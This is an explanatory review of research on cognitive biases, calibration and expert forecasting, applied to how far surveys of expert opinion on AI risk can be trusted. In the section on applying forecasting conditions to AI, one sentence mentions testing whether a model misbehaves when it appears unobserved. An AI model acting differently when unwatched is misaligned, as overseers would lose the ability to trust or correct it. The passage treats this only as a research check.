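# Cognitive biases in experts and laypeople, and how far to trust expert judgment of AI risk

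## What counts as a bias, an expert and an accurate forecast

Since the early 1970s psychologists have documented regular errors, called cognitive biases, in how people judge uncertain events. Trained people make many of them too. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which set out most of the founding examples, noted that experts fall into the same errors "when they think intuitively". This affects how much weight expert opinion should get on AI risk, meaning the chance that AI causes large-scale harm, because governments and the public have little else to go on.

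Finding a bias in experts isn't enough to decide how far to trust them. A doctor can be overconfident about her diagnoses and still diagnose far better than her patients would.

### Bias and random error

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, which can be a true value or a rule of logic or statistics, such as a law of probability. Without a standard, an observer can report only that people disagree. "Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging more people's answers won't remove them.

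Tversky and Kahneman compared biases to mistakes about distance. The more sharply people see an object, the nearer they judge it to be. This rule works fairly well, but it makes hills look too far away in haze and too near in clear air. A climber who knows this can correct for it, though a summit in clear air will still look too near. Tversky and Kahneman distinguished such errors from wishful thinking because several of them persisted even when experimenters paid people for correct answers.

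Random error has no direction. Gigerenzer (2016), in *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, gives the standard way of splitting the two:

total error = (bias)² + variance + ε

Bias is the distance between the average judgment and the truth, variance is the spread of the individual judgments around their average, and ε is the error no method could remove. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, illustrates the formula with two darts players. "Ms. Bias" lands every dart low and to the right in a tight bunch, and she scores better than "Mr. Variance", whose darts average out exactly on the bull's-eye but are scattered all around it.

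### The biases themselves

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they saw beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65.

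*Base-rate neglect* means ignoring how often something happens in the relevant class of cases once you have some detail about the case at hand. In another early experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. One group heard that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence, the first group's odds on "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the second group's. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Even when a sketch carried no information about occupation, both groups put the chance of "engineer" at 50%, instead of the 70% or 30% implied by their pool.

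*Availability* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that an expedition will seem very dangerous to someone who can vividly picture many difficulties, and too safe to someone who can't think of the important dangers.

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. A milder error is to overestimate the chance that a long chain of events will all happen. Most people in one experiment preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. Tversky and Kahneman concluded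 that people overestimate how likely a plan is to succeed, because every step has to work, and underestimate how likely a complex system such as a nuclear reactor is to fail, because the failure of any essential part is enough. Arguments about AI risk take both forms, so we would expect people to overestimate the risk when an argument describes a chain of steps that must all happen, and to underestimate it when an argument describes many separate ways for things to go wrong.

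*Scope neglect* is a failure to respond to size, as when someone would pay about as much to prevent a thousand deaths as to prevent a million. A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an operation sounds better if patients are told "90% survive" than if they are told "10% die".

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of *overconfidence*: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure of one's beliefs. The first two do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. People who are too sure of their beliefs give ranges for unknown quantities that too often miss the true value. Tversky and Kahneman reported this error in both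 naive and sophisticated subjects.

How confident people seem depends a good deal on how they are asked. In one study, people named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that they would give odds of 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a particular side of it. A second group saw the median values from the first and stated the odds themselves. Their median answer was 3 to 1. Although the two questions were logically equivalent, the first group was overconfident and the second underconfident.

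The remaining biases concern a person's own beliefs. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an event has happened, to overstate how likely it was beforehand. *Myside bias*, which many authors call confirmation bias, is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself, which makes it easy for two camps in an argument to accuse each other of bias.

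### How the catalogue grew, and what is wrong with it

Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 report listed thirteen errors under three heuristics, or mental shortcuts: judging by resemblance (representativeness), judging by availability, and adjusting from an anchor. *Science* published a version as *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which more than 420 publications had cited by 1983, according to Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in *This Week's Citation Classic*. Economists took up the idea, and the lists of biases grew. In 2016, Gigerenzer counted 175 on Wikipedia's list.

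That number is inflated, because many entries overlap. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) trace 17 biases that psychologists had mostly studied separately to six basic beliefs, such as "I make correct assessments of the world", combined with the general tendency to process information in line with what one believes. On their account, the bias blind spot and the hostile media effect (partisans on both sides seeing the same news report as slanted against them) come from the same belief and differ only in what the experimenter measured. They offer this as a framework for discussion, and it still needs direct tests.

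Other biases distort judgment in opposite directions. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* treats anchoring and confirmation bias as giving too much weight to prior beliefs, and base-rate neglect and availability as giving too much weight to striking new evidence. If that is right, it is useful to know which of the two errors an expert's task makes more likely, but we would learn very little from counting her biases.

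Some of the listed biases may not be biases at all. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accuses researchers of seeing systematic error where there is only random error or no verifiable error. He also argues that a statistical rule is not automatically the right standard for every situation. Loss aversion, the idea that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, is one of the field's best-known findings, but he cites a 2018 review by Gal and Rucker which concluded that the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. In another review he cites, Arkes and colleagues looked for real-world harm. Among more than a hundred studies of people with inconsistent preferences (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A), they found none showing that anyone could repeatedly exploit such a person for money. They also found little evidence of harm in hundreds of studies of framing.

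In a 1996 reply, quoted in Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Kahneman and Tversky complained that Gigerenzer attributed to them assumptions they had never made. The record supports them on one point, since their 1973 report did call heuristics "quite useful" in general. The question of whether biases do harm is harder to dismiss. Gigerenzer himself grants that a lack of evidence for harm doesn't prove there is none, but it does mean that a bias found in a laboratory is weak evidence about an expert's real work until someone has looked for it there.

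### Who the groups are

Studies of expert judgment compare four kinds of people. Domain experts have training and professional standing in the subject of the question. Superforecasters are generalists whom forecasting tournament organisers selected for high measured accuracy, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Decision-makers, such as legislators, officials, judges and executives, hold offices in which their judgments have consequences. Laypeople are students or other members of the public with no special training in the subject.

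Only the superforecasters got their label by making good forecasts. A professor of machine learning got hers by doing research, which may or may not teach anyone to predict, and a minister got his by being elected or appointed. The superforecasters' record is also limited, because it comes from predicting a year of world politics, which is different from predicting several decades of technology.

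The labels "expert" and "layperson" are also imprecise. The undergraduates and high-school students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments both count as laypeople, though neither group is a sample of the public. The same report describes experienced research psychologists who put too much faith in small samples. They used statistics in their work, but their expertise was in psychology, so they could be classed either as experts who erred in their own work or as laypeople in probability theory.

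The difficulty is worse with AI, because no profession covers everything that determines whether AI will cause a disaster by some date. That depends on how the technology develops and on what companies, armies and governments do with it. The respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times, are published AI researchers. They know how engineers build AI systems but may know no more than a well-read citizen about how states behave in a crisis. Security scholars would have the opposite gap in their knowledge. A claim about what "experts think" therefore means little unless the reader knows who answered and what they are expert in.

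### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. About 80% of the events she calls 80% likely should happen. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people could check this by keeping a tally, but that they notice only whether each event happened, and hardly anyone naturally groups events by the probability they gave them.

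The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau couldn't improve by stating probabilities they didn't believe. The version now in common use is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

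Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten. A forecaster who says 80% every day is off by 0.2 on each rainy day and by 0.8 on each dry one. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, and their average over the ten days is 0.16. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Someone who says 100% every day scores 0 on each rainy day and 1 on each dry one, which averages to 0.20.

There is a simple formula behind these numbers. If an event happens with frequency *p* and a forecaster always says *q*, the score is

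*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

With *p* at 0.8, the first term is 0.16, which is the lowest score anyone can get by repeating the same forecast every day. The second term, the penalty for bad calibration, is 0.09 for someone who always says 50% and 0.04 for someone who always says 100%, so the overconfident forecaster gets the better score.

To do better than 0.16 she has to tell the days apart. Say she gives 100% on six days, all of them wet, and 50% on the other four, two of them wet. She is exactly as well calibrated as the person who always said 80%, but her score is 0.10. Brier warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't by itself show how useful the forecasts are. He worked through ten real forecasts from a spell with rain on three days. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately,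 so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are double those in common use.)

The score is much less useful for rare events. If something happens in 1% of cases, a person who always says 0% scores 0.0100 and a person who always says 5% scores 0.0115. The first has ruled the event out and the second has overstated its chance fivefold, but telling them apart by their scores would take a very large number of questions.

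### Biased, accurate, and more accurate than whom

Whether a group is biased, whether it is accurate, and whether it is more accurate than another group are separate questions, and a yes to one does not answer the other two.

Suppose an event happens in 20% of cases and every expert says 30%. The experts are biased upwards, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better. Half the laypeople say 0% and half say 40%, so they have no bias as a group, but each of them scores 0.20. A biased expert is therefore the better choice for someone who can consult only one person, but the average of all the laypeople's answers is better still, with a score of 0.16. Averaging removes scatter but not bias, which matters when a survey reports only the median answer of some hundreds of researchers.

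A person can also pass every laboratory test and forecast badly. A statistician might use the base rate correctly in the engineer and lawyer problem and ignore the wheel of fortune in the anchoring experiment, but know nothing about coalition governments. If she is asked how likely each of fifty coalitions is to fall within the year, she may sensibly say 50% every time. If a fifth of them fall, her Brier score is 0.25. A political scientist who gets the engineer problem wrong but always says 30% gets a better score, 0.17.

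For the outcomes that matter most in AI risk, researchers can currently study only the question about bias directly. Nobody can compute a Brier score for forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers can score the same people on nearer events or other subjects, but then they have to assume that skill in those forecasts carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

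## When expertise should reduce error

Whether skill at one kind of forecast carries over to another depends on how people acquire skill. Psychologists disagreed about this for decades. Those who followed Tversky and Kahneman looked for mistakes in professional judgment and found many. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, including Gary Klein, studied firefighters, nurses and naval officers at work and were impressed by their judgment. After several years of trying to identify their differences, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed about when a professional's intuition deserves trust.

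### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Klein had studied fire commanders, who have no time to list their options. They usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, imagined the plan playing out, and changed it only if they spotted a flaw. Other researchers found that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

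Kahneman's formative experience was the opposite. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he got to know each one and could tell how they would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about the situation calls up what the expert remembers from earlier cases. This only works if the environment contains valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. If either condition is missing, an intuition can be right only by luck.

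Valid cues needn't give certainty. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good bets pay off over time and players can learn to spot them. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, the price would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein group long-range political forecasts with share prices. They point out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

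That last judgment is stronger than their evidence for it. They rely mainly on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. This result could mean that nobody can predict political events that far ahead, as they conclude, or that political experts never learned how.

Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who guessed which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each guess by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his guesses came true. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give more ordinary cases. Managers learn how well the people they hired perform,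 but not how well the people they rejected would have performed. Shopkeepers who sell out of a product don't learn how many more they could have sold, so they come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial incentive to get it right. Similarly, when people act on a good warning and prevent a disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

People can't tell whether their own intuitions came from skill or from a mental shortcut. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can make someone very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how confident an expert sounds and asking whether her field is predictable and whether she has had the chance to learn it.

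### Which tasks produce good experts

The psychologist James Shanteau, who studied many professions, had reached a similar view earlier. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists mostly studied people who work on unchanging problems, such as physicists.

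His review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. The good performers tended to judge things rather than people. They worked on stable, recurring problems that could be broken into parts, got feedback, and often had tools. Because these features tend to occur together, the lists can't show which of them matters most.

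Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal for professionals. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. A financial analyst can often say what a company is worth, but Larrick and Feiler note that predicting changes in its share price is nearly impossible, even though the two questions sound alike.

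Kahneman thought that fractionated expertise helps explain overconfidence. Professionals gain confidence from plentiful feedback on short-term tasks, then carry it over to long-term questions where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An AI researcher could easily do the same. She finds out within hours or days whether her code works and whether a change improved her model, but this teaches her very little about what AI will do to the world in thirty years.

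The weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists Klein knew usually refused to answer questions outside their competence, perhaps because they personally suffered the consequences of their mistakes. AI researchers face no penalty for giving a wrong probability of catastrophe in a survey, so we have less reason to expect such caution from them.

### Why knowing more may not improve prediction

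If a field's cues are weak, an expert may know a great deal about it and still predict badly. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviewed fields in which people use known facts to predict a complicated outcome, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Simple statistical formulas often did better than the experts. Training helped in some of these fields, but experience on the job added little. In Hambrick's (1998) summary, professionals and graduate students did equally well at some kinds of clinical assessment, and both beat novices. Full-time radiologists, in the same summary, were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

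They favour the explanation that experts rely on "configural" rules, in which the importance of one fact depends on another. A formula for graduate admissions might add up grades and test scores with fixed weights. An expert is more likely to reason that an applicant deserves consideration if both are above some cutoff. Such rules are easier to use than a weighted sum, and they make better stories. In one case, a woman hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist inferred that she imagined dying or leaving him, like Poe's Lenore. Experts can also nearly always find a rule to fit a case, since even six facts can be paired in 15 ways. But a rule that explains one case well may fail in others.

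Experts are also inconsistent. They often judge the same case differently on different days, which makes them less accurate. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same weights every time. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even formulas with roughly chosen weights, such as equal ones, tend to beat clinical intuition.

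In a review of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding from this that experts are inept. Most of the tasks had weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. People usually find strong cues when feedback is fast.

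A formula also has requirements that many forecasting problems don't meet. According to Kahneman and Klein, these include trustworthy variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that will probably stay the same. Predicting next year's AI test scores meets most of these requirements, so a forecaster can fit a trend line to past scores. But a formula can't replace an expert in predicting an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar cases to fit it to.

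### Intelligence and rational thinking

Experts are usually intelligent, but intelligence may not protect them from many biases. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who have studied the question since the 1990s, argue that intelligence and rational thinking are largely separate. In the seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they found no correlation between cognitive ability and many classic biases, including anchoring, framing effects, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and myside bias.

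Some errors, such as denominator neglect, did become less common as ability rose. People make this error when they prefer a 9-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance because nine winning tickets seem better than one. Earlier work by the same pair, which Larrick and Feiler cite, linked higher test scores to less overconfidence and less hindsight bias. Even when ability reduces an error, many able people may still make it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

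According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, biases such as framing are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. A clever person who sees both "90% survive" and "10% die" can notice that they mean the same thing and answer consistently. If she sees only one version, as experts at work usually do, she has nothing to alert her to the framing.

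Of all the biases, myside bias has the weakest link with ability. Stanovich's group split a large sample of university students into halves by ability and compared them on 15 political questions where the students' prior views coloured their judgment. The higher-ability half was no less biased on any of them. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* reports the same pattern across many kinds of test. The samples included only students, so the range of ability was narrow, which tends to hide correlations. But experts in a given field also differ little in ability, so ability is probably not much help in identifying the less biased ones.

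Intelligent people don't seem to be better at noticing their own biases either. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people who scored higher on cognitive ability and reflective thinking had a slightly larger bias blind spot and were generally no less prone to the biases. Separate tests are needed to establish whether the same holds for working professionals.

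Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made the stronger claim that skill with numbers makes people more polarised. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues (2017) gave some of about 1,100 American adults a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, against 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the biggest number. Numerate people were more likely to work out that the cream did worse. Other participants saw the same kind of table about a handgun ban and crime. There, numerate people tended to get the right answer only when it suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives were furthest apart among the most numerate.

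Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2020) reported a similar pattern with figures about climate change, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Being good with numbers probably gives little protection from myside bias, but it is still unclear whether it makes the bias worse.

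### What averaging can't remove

One response to these failings is to average the answers of many experts, which has improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Averaging helps less when the experts make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each expert's error has variance *s*² and that any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* experts comes from adding up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of size *r·s*², then dividing by *n*². This simplifies to

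*r·s*² + (1 − *r*)·*s*²/*n*

Only the second term shrinks as more experts join. The table gives the error variance left after averaging, as a share of one expert's.

| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 60% |

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the estimates of a hundred experts reduces error only about as much as averaging those of three independent ones, and adding another nine hundred barely helps. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the experts share.

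AI researchers are likely to share errors because they read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and hear each other's forecasts. Adding experts from a different profession can therefore help more than adding more AI researchers. Suppose a survey asks fifty AI researchers and fifty security scholars, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group but none between the groups. The error variance of the overall average would be about 16% of a single expert's, roughly half of what it would be with a hundred AI researchers. Including the security scholars would still help even if their individual error variance were nearly three times that of the AI researchers.

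Agreement among experts is a poor guide to how reliable their average is. If each expert's error has variance *s*² and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*, the variance within the group is on average only (1 − *r*)·*s*², because a shared error doesn't spread their answers apart. As the correlation rises, the experts agree more and their average becomes less reliable. Researchers can measure the correlation only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which they can't do for an AI catastrophe.

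### Applying the conditions to forecasts of AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used the research on expert tasks to argue that predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are likely to be very unreliable. They also reported that expert and non-expert predictions looked no different, citing the analysis of 95 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). That finding was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 54% of predictions by people working on general-purpose AI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These percentages are based on very few predictions, and they can't show which group was right. Since no group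 could have learned from earlier arrivals of human-level AI, the gap may reflect who chooses to work in each field.

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems) come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Past scores help predict future ones, forecasters get a numerical answer within a year, and there are many benchmarks to practise on. People who regularly make such forecasts and check them should become better calibrated and beat laypeople. AI researchers who build systems but never check their predictions should have a smaller advantage over laypeople, and a simple trend line may be hard for anyone to beat. The conditions still aren't ideal, because methods change quickly and researchers replace a benchmark once most systems do well on it.

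We expect expertise to reduce error less in forecasts of the year in which AI will be able to do a particular job. A forecaster might find out whether they were right only a few times in a career, and people may argue about whether the event has happened. We expect experts to know more than laypeople about what current systems can't do, but to be too confident about the date.

People who forecast the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 get almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Over 74 years, these add up to about 52% and 7%. But ten years without a catastrophe would raise the odds in favor of the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.09. If the first forecaster thinks most of the danger lies in later decades, even that small shift mostly disappears. We would therefore expect experts' answers to depend heavily on their prior beliefs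 and the wording of the question, and their confidence to be a poor guide to their accuracy. This gives no reason to think the true risk is either high or low.

This argument is limited to intuition, which is what Kahneman and Klein were writing about. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100 without feedback on it because their equations have correctly predicted many others. Larrick and Feiler make a related point about learning in groups. People don't have to find out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous if earlier generations have passed that knowledge on. An expert on AI risk could in principle rely on a well-tested theory in the same way, and then we should judge the theory rather than her intuition. So far, no theory of how advanced AI affects societies has passed such tests.

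Experts do get feedback on some parts of the question, however. Researchers can check within months whether a safety method still works on a newer system, or whether a model misbehaves when it appears to be unobserved. Forecasters could build a track record on questions like these. But to estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would still have to judge how the parts fit together and how governments and companies would respond, and they can't practise those judgments.

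## Experiments that give professionals and laypeople the same problems

If practice with good feedback protects experts from error, professionals should beat laypeople on problems that resemble their daily work. The most direct test is to give both groups the same problem. Experimenters usually write a vignette, a short made-up case such as a patient with a test result or a defendant awaiting sentence. Sometimes a calculation gives the right answer. When there isn't one, experimenters can write two versions that differ only in something that shouldn't matter and see whether people treat them differently.

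Many of the best-known experiments tested only professionals. They can show that doctors or judges are biased, but not whether laypeople would have done any better.

### A positive test for a rare disease

In 1978, Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

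Imagine testing 1,000 people. One of them has the disease, and we can assume that the test finds it, since the question doesn't mention missed cases. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, test positive too. Only one of the 51 positive results belongs to a sick person, so the chance is about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the Harvard group gave the correct answer and 45% said 95%. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014) repeated the question with 61 people at one hospital and got nearly the same result, with 14 right and 27 saying 95%. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 2 of 10 medical students and 6 of 25 attending (senior) physicians were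 right. That leaves 6 of the other 26, most of whom were interns and residents. Seniority made no visible difference, though the groups were small.

People who say 95% have probably subtracted 5% from 100%. That gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative, and it doesn't account for almost everyone being healthy.

Some of the errors come from the wording of the problem. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote it using counts of people and asked how many of those who tested positive would have the disease, 72% of their participants answered correctly. Their version also made clear that the test catches every case. Johnson and Tubau report that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found a similar gap on other problems of this kind, with about 50% correct for counts and 16% for percentages. Counts make the groups easier to picture and leave less arithmetic to do. A doctor who fails the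 percentage version may therefore still be able to use a base rate given as a number of patients.

Neither hospital study had a lay comparison group. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems, all in percentages, to 30 German hospital doctors and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer, from 0 to 4, and gained that many points if the answer was right or lost that many if it was wrong.

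The doctors averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83. The difference divided by the typical spread within the groups, which psychologists call *d*, was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.66, so the doctors may have had no advantage or a fairly large one. The students were also a harder comparison for the doctors than the public would be, because psychology students take statistics courses.

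Among the doctors, the 19 specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, and the 11 residents, still in training, averaged −1.24 (*d* = 0.79). Experience may have taught the senior doctors to take base rates into account, or better reasoners may have been more likely to reach senior posts. The interval for *d* runs from 0.01 to 1.55, so the gap could also be mostly due to chance.

Ordinary practice might not teach this skill. Suppose a doctor uses the Harvard test only on patients whose symptoms already suggest the disease, and 30% of them have it. A positive result then means a 90% chance of disease, so a doctor who always assumes 95% will seldom notice a problem. The same habit would mislead her badly if she began screening people without symptoms. Hefter and colleagues quote figures from Germany's public health institute showing that a positive result on a rapid coronavirus test meant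 an 82% chance of infection when one person in ten was infected, but only 2% when 5 people in 10,000 were.

### Anchors in house prices and prison sentences

Estate agents get better feedback on prices than most doctors get on screening tests, because they learn what each house sells for. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took 21 agents and 48 business students to see a house for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Everyone got the same information packet except for the asking price, which had four versions ranging from $65,900 to $83,900. The agents' average valuation was $67,811 with the lowest asking price and $75,190 with the highest, a rise equal to 41% of the $18,000 difference in asking price. The students' average rose from $63,571 to $72,196, or 48% of the difference. Students tended to admit that the asking price had influenced them, while agents denied it.

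The experiment had only about five agents for each asking price, far too few to show whether agents were less susceptible than students. An asking price can also carry information about a house, so people may have been right to give it some weight. The agents were still wrong about how they had reached their valuations.

Legal researchers have tested anchors that carry less information. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) describes an experiment in which 167 US federal magistrate judges read about a serious injury and set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. The review also describes a German experiment in which criminal judges read that the prosecutor wanted either 12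 or 34 months in prison for the same crime. Their sentences averaged 17.6 and 24.4 months respectively, and their experience made no difference to the effect.

Those judges might reasonably have assumed that the prosecutor knew something. To rule this out, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had 52 German lawyers, most of them early in their careers, roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand for a repeat shoplifter. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that they always added up to 3 or 9. Lawyers who rolled a 3 gave an average of about 5 months on probation, and those who rolled a 9 gave nearly 8. The experiment shows that legal training doesn't remove anchoring, but it can't show whether training reduces it, because no laypeople took part.

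Anchoring in general has held up well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues in the Many Labs project repeated a set of anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found large effects. Most participants were students or internet volunteers. A 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on legal decisions, by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, also found an overall anchoring effect.

### Wording and order

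Experiments have often found that framing affects experts about as much as laypeople. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients would die during the operation or soon after. When participants read how many patients lived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they read how many died. The wording swayed doctors about as much as patients.

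Managers may be able to protect themselves from being swayed by how a choice is worded if they first draw a diagram of what they think will cause what. In an experiment that Berthet reviews, management students played a board member choosing between a safe and a risky strategy. When the case described the outcomes as gains, 45.5% chose the safe strategy, but when it described them as losses, 9% did. Among other students, who drew the diagram first, 36.4% chose the safe strategy under either wording. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern. The groups must have been small, however, since 10, 2 and 8 people out of 22 would produce these percentages.

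Philosophers ought to be especially resistant to the effects of the order in which cases are presented, because their training teaches them to look for morally irrelevant differences between cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with more than 300 professional philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. In another, flipping a switch diverts it toward one person. People who judge the pushing case first tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly.

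The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It even changed whether they endorsed general principles, such as the idea that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a framing problem about a deadly disease, in which a programme either "saves" some people or lets the rest "die". They also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case. Philosophers were again no less affected than other academics, and the delay didn't help. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or specialised in it, did no better. Philosophers practise on such dilemmas for years but never learn from an outcome that they judged one wrongly, so the result fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled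 intuition.

### Professionals who did worse than students

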